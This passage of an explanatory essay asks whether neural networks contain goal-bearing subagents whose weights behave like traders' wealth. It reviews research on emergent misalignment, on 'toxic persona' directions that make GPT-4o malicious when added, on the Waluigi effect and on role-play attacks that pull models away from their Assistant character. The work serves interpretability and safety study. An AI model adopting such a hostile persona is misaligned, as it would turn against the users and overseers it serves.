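If the market model were true of a trained network, an investigator who could inspect it should find parts that each make their own predictions or recommendations, and that keep making them when the other parts are switched off. Each part should have a measurable weight that determines how much it influences the whole network. During training, that weight should rise and fall with how well the part has performed. If the parts bet like Kelly bettors, the weights would change by Bayes' rule.

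### One price, many sets of traders

Outputs alone can't show where one subagent ends and another begins. Marge placed the same bets as A and B together, so even the number of bettors is uncertain.

In that example, A always gives heads a 60% chance, B always gives it 10%, and they start with equal wealth. Suppose two other agents, C and D, replace them, also with equal wealth. C gives A's hypothesis a 75% chance and B's 25%, and D does the reverse. C's probability of heads is 47.5% and D's is 22.5%, which average 35%, the same as for A and B. The prices also match after every later sequence of tosses, because each pair starts with half its money on each hypothesis.

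If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, A ends up with nearly all the wealth in the first market and B with almost none. In the second market, C and D both learn the true odds, and their shares settle at 75% and 25%. The first market therefore ends up with one dominant goal and the second keeps two, even though the two markets always have the same prices.

Under logarithmic pooling, even more combinations of subagents can produce the same behavior. For example, a robot might forage on half its days and hide on the other half. Two subagents with equal weights could produce this if one gave foraging a probability of 80% and the other 20%, or if one gave it 99% and the other 1%. So could a subagent with a third of the weight that gives foraging 94% and one with two thirds that gives it 20%. The robot's behavior alone therefore doesn't show how strongly its subagents disagree.

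Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. An investigator can choose some of the subagents in advance, and others that complete the split will always exist. Someone who suspects that a network contains a malicious subagent can therefore write down a decomposition that includes one, so the decomposition by itself is not evidence that the network contains it.

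### Weights without goals

An investigator who somehow found the right boundaries between subagents and read every weight would know which subagents had done well. In the neutral case, where goals affect neither bets nor saving, the weights carry no information about the successful subagents' goals.

A subagent's goals have to be inferred from its choices, which also depend on its beliefs. A subagent that always steers north may expect food there, or it may like the north. Moving the food south while the subagent watches would separate these two explanations. It would take another experiment to tell whether the subagent wants food or the reward that food brings.

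### A committee without a utility function

The investigator might ignore the individual subagents and look for one utility function that describes the whole system. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, once argued that a market of utility maximisers generally has no such function, even if nobody can exploit it, because its choices depend on its history.

Suppose a robot can trade food for shelter with outsiders at one for one. Its food subagent keeps two thirds of its wealth in food and the rest in shelter, and its predator subagent does the opposite. With 60 units of wealth each, they hold 60 of food and 60 of shelter between them. They then bet 30 units on a coin toss. If the food subagent wins, it has 90 units and its rival has 30, and the robot sells shelter until it holds 70 of food and 50 of shelter. If the predator subagent wins, the robot sells food instead. The toss determines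 which way the robot trades, even though prices and the robot's total wealth stay the same. To someone who tracked only prices and total wealth, the robot would seem to have no stable preference.

Wentworth also argued that any such system could be viewed as a committee of subagents. Four years later he reversed this view in *Why Not Subagents?*, after Nate Soares persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. In the essay's example, two people share a pizza and either can veto a change of topping. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 1, 2 and 3 to David, and 2, 3 and 1 to John. John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

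Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up their vetoes in advance, these rise to 2.5 and 2. But if pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected utility by 0.25. They can fix this by drawing lots so that David gives up his veto with a probability of only one third, and both then gain 0.25. Wentworth concludes that subagents have an incentive to keep making such contracts until they act like a single utility maximiser.

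Without contracts, the system's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the subagents, which nobody can see from outside, and even with complete contracts, those choices may show no trace of the subagents that produced them. The argument also assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely. Wentworth suggests that bets or insurance might help if they disagree, but in Critch and Russell's agreement such bets keep changing the weights on the parties' goals. Parts of a neural network may also be unable to make contracts.

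### Adding probabilities or multiplying them

Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling, which averages the subagents' probabilities, with logarithmic pooling, which they favour. In most neural networks, logarithmic pooling amounts to adding logits, the scores that the last layer turns into probabilities. It also lets a subagent veto an outcome by giving it zero probability.

The next table applies one of their constructions to the robot, with equal weights.

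| Outcome | Food subagent | Predator subagent | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the nest | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Forage | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.011 |
| Hide | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.011 |

If welfare is again the logarithm of a subagent's own probability, each subagent's welfare averages −0.33 when it acts alone. The logarithmic pool raises this to −0.20, and the linear pool lowers it to −0.56.

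Linear pooling always fails in this way because an average of different distributions is more uncertain than its members are on average. With two outcomes, a logarithmic pool of 80% and 60% falls between them, so the subagent that said 60% gains and the other loses. With a third outcome, both can gain, because the pool can concentrate probability on an outcome they agree about.

The food subagent counts as better off even though foraging, the one thing that sets it apart from its rival, has become nine times rarer. The result depends on treating each subagent's most expected outcome as its favourite. A subagent that wanted food but expected to stay at home would be worse off.

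Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. When a system can be divided into subagents that all gain, that division survives small changes in the system's overall behaviour. But a subagent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses.

### Strengthening a persona or drawing out its opposite

Lee and colleagues apply this framework to the Waluigi effect, named after a video-game villain. Users have found that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile character. In the mathematics, "Luigi" is a benevolent subagent and "Waluigi" one that leans the other way. For small changes in the weights βᵢ, the logarithm of the system's probability for outcome o changes by about

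Σ Δβᵢ · vᵢ(o),

where vᵢ(o) measures how much more than usual subagent i favours that outcome.

Suppose Luigi's profile v has size 1, and a developer raises Luigi's weight by 0.1 but limits the total change in the system to 0.04. The other subagents then have to cancel at least 0.06. If those that lean Luigi's way keep their weights, the cancellation must come from more weight on Waluigi. A developer who allows a total change of 0.1 or more doesn't force Waluigi's weight up, and training is usually meant to change behaviour.

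A further theorem compares two ways of making bad outcomes rarer when the system may move only a fixed distance from its starting point. To a first approximation, drawing Waluigi out and then suppressing it makes bad outcomes rarer than strengthening Luigi alone does. The theorem concerns the best achievable change and gives no method for finding Waluigi in a real model. Lee and colleagues treat the names as heuristic labels for components of a probability model, which need not match any circuit or persona in a trained network.

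### Directions that change a model's character

Interpretability researchers look for such components in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, which made it malicious on unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million directions, they kept the 1,000 that had become more active on average after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave.

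The strongest of the ten directions that stood out, the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, but misalignment appeared in behavioural tests only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

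Wang and colleagues suggest that training amplifies these personas because they make the bad answers more probable, which reduces the error. This resembles a trader growing rich on accurate predictions. But 6,000 examples of insecure code produced one of these models, and about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. If influence were a running total of evidence, each secure example would have had to count for about 50 insecure ones. A more likely explanation is that gradient descent makes only small changes once a model fits its data, so long training doesn't keep adding to a persona's influence the way long betting adds to a trader's wealth.

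The bad character also involves several directions with different effects. The toxic persona direction produces illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a direction linked to sarcasm does produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single direction.

The approach worked on four models with downloadable weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Steering with single directions made up to 62% of answers misaligned, and it also brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these directions, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the persona selection model's account of where characters come from.

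In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters by having three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaging the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among roles. The main dimension runs from the models' normal Assistant character to theatrical or fantastical ones. Preventing activations from drifting too far from the Assistant end cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

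Hundreds of characters that share so few dimensions can't have hundreds of independent accounts, because moving one moves many others. A position on the main axis doesn't identify a character either. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon is more likely to help with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single straight direction captures the Assistant.

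They also tested what moves a model along the axis. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on that message rather than on its previous position. A persona with a balance to draw on during a conversation should have kept more of its earlier position. Training could still have set balances that determine where each conversation starts.

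These experiments show that certain directions cause certain behaviour, but not that the model contains subagents. A direction has no predictions of its own and affects the output only through the rest of the network. Steering would have the same visible effect whether it put a hidden character in control or strengthened a trait, such as malice or sarcasm, in the only character there is.

### Weights that follow a record

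Better evidence for changing weights comes from small networks whose possible strategies researchers can write down. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on puzzles such as guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. Two possible strategies are a memorising predictor, which assumes that the urn is one of those seen in training, and a generalising predictor, which allows for any urn.

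A weighted average of these two predictors reproduced the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The weights followed a Bayesian formula with three adjustable constants, which gives a predictor more weight for accuracy and less for complexity. In market terms, the more complex trader starts with less wealth and gains more by predicting accurately. If memorising saves 0.01 nats per effective example but carries a complexity penalty of 20 nats, it catches up with generalising after 2,000 effective examples. This explains why some networks generalise at first and later switch to memorising.

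*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar succession, using four predictors and sequences in which each item depends on the one before. The network's error plateaued close to the errors of particular predictors, and the network switched abruptly between strategies.

Similar arithmetic describes what happens within a prompt in large language models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers from a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, while also steering its activations. The two effects added up in the log odds of an answer that matched the persona. Steering acted like a change in the persona's starting wealth, and the examples acted like its winnings. Predictions from this additive model correlated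 at 0.98 with the network's probabilities on held-out data. The evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, unlike winnings in a Kelly market. If it grew as the square root of that number, 100 examples would count ten times as much as one.

These are the closest matches to wealth that changes with a track record, but the researchers chose the competitors. A fit to outputs shows that a network behaves like a mixture of two predictors, but this reveals little about its parts, as the example of C and D shows. The memorising and generalising predictors also have no goals.

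### A test for subagents

To tell a subagent from a direction, researchers could begin with a model whose contents they know, as Barzdukas and colleagues did when they installed Alice and Bob. Suppose they give Alice the goal of collecting food with a simulated robot and Bob the goal of avoiding predators. They also make the two disagree about something unrelated. Alice thinks any tram in a certain town has an 80% chance of being blue, and Bob thinks the chance is 40%. A second team that knows none of this then searches the activations for separate parts and tests what it finds.

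Strengthening Bob should make the robot pursue safety by whatever means suits the situation, such as freezing in one room and running in another. Strengthening a direction that only promotes freezing would make it freeze in both rooms.

The team would then train the model only on reports about trams, including ten reports in a row of blue trams. Alice gave each of these ten reports twice the probability that Bob did, so in a Kelly market the odds in her favour would grow 1,024-fold. If she began with 1% of the weight, she would end with 91%, and the robot would collect more food although no report mentioned robots. Gradient descent need not follow this rate, so the size of the shift matters less than whether it grows with the gap in accuracy. Reports that Alice and Bob predicted equally well should not change the robot's behaviour.

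Switching parts off can also distinguish cases that the bets alone cannot. Removing A from a coin market made up of A and B leaves a bettor that stays at 10%, while removing C from one made up of C and D leaves a bettor that starts at 22.5% and moves towards 60% as heads come up. The team should run the same search on a model with a single policy and one adjustable trait, such as long-windedness. If the search finds two subagents there too, its success with Alice and Bob is weak evidence that it detects real subagents.
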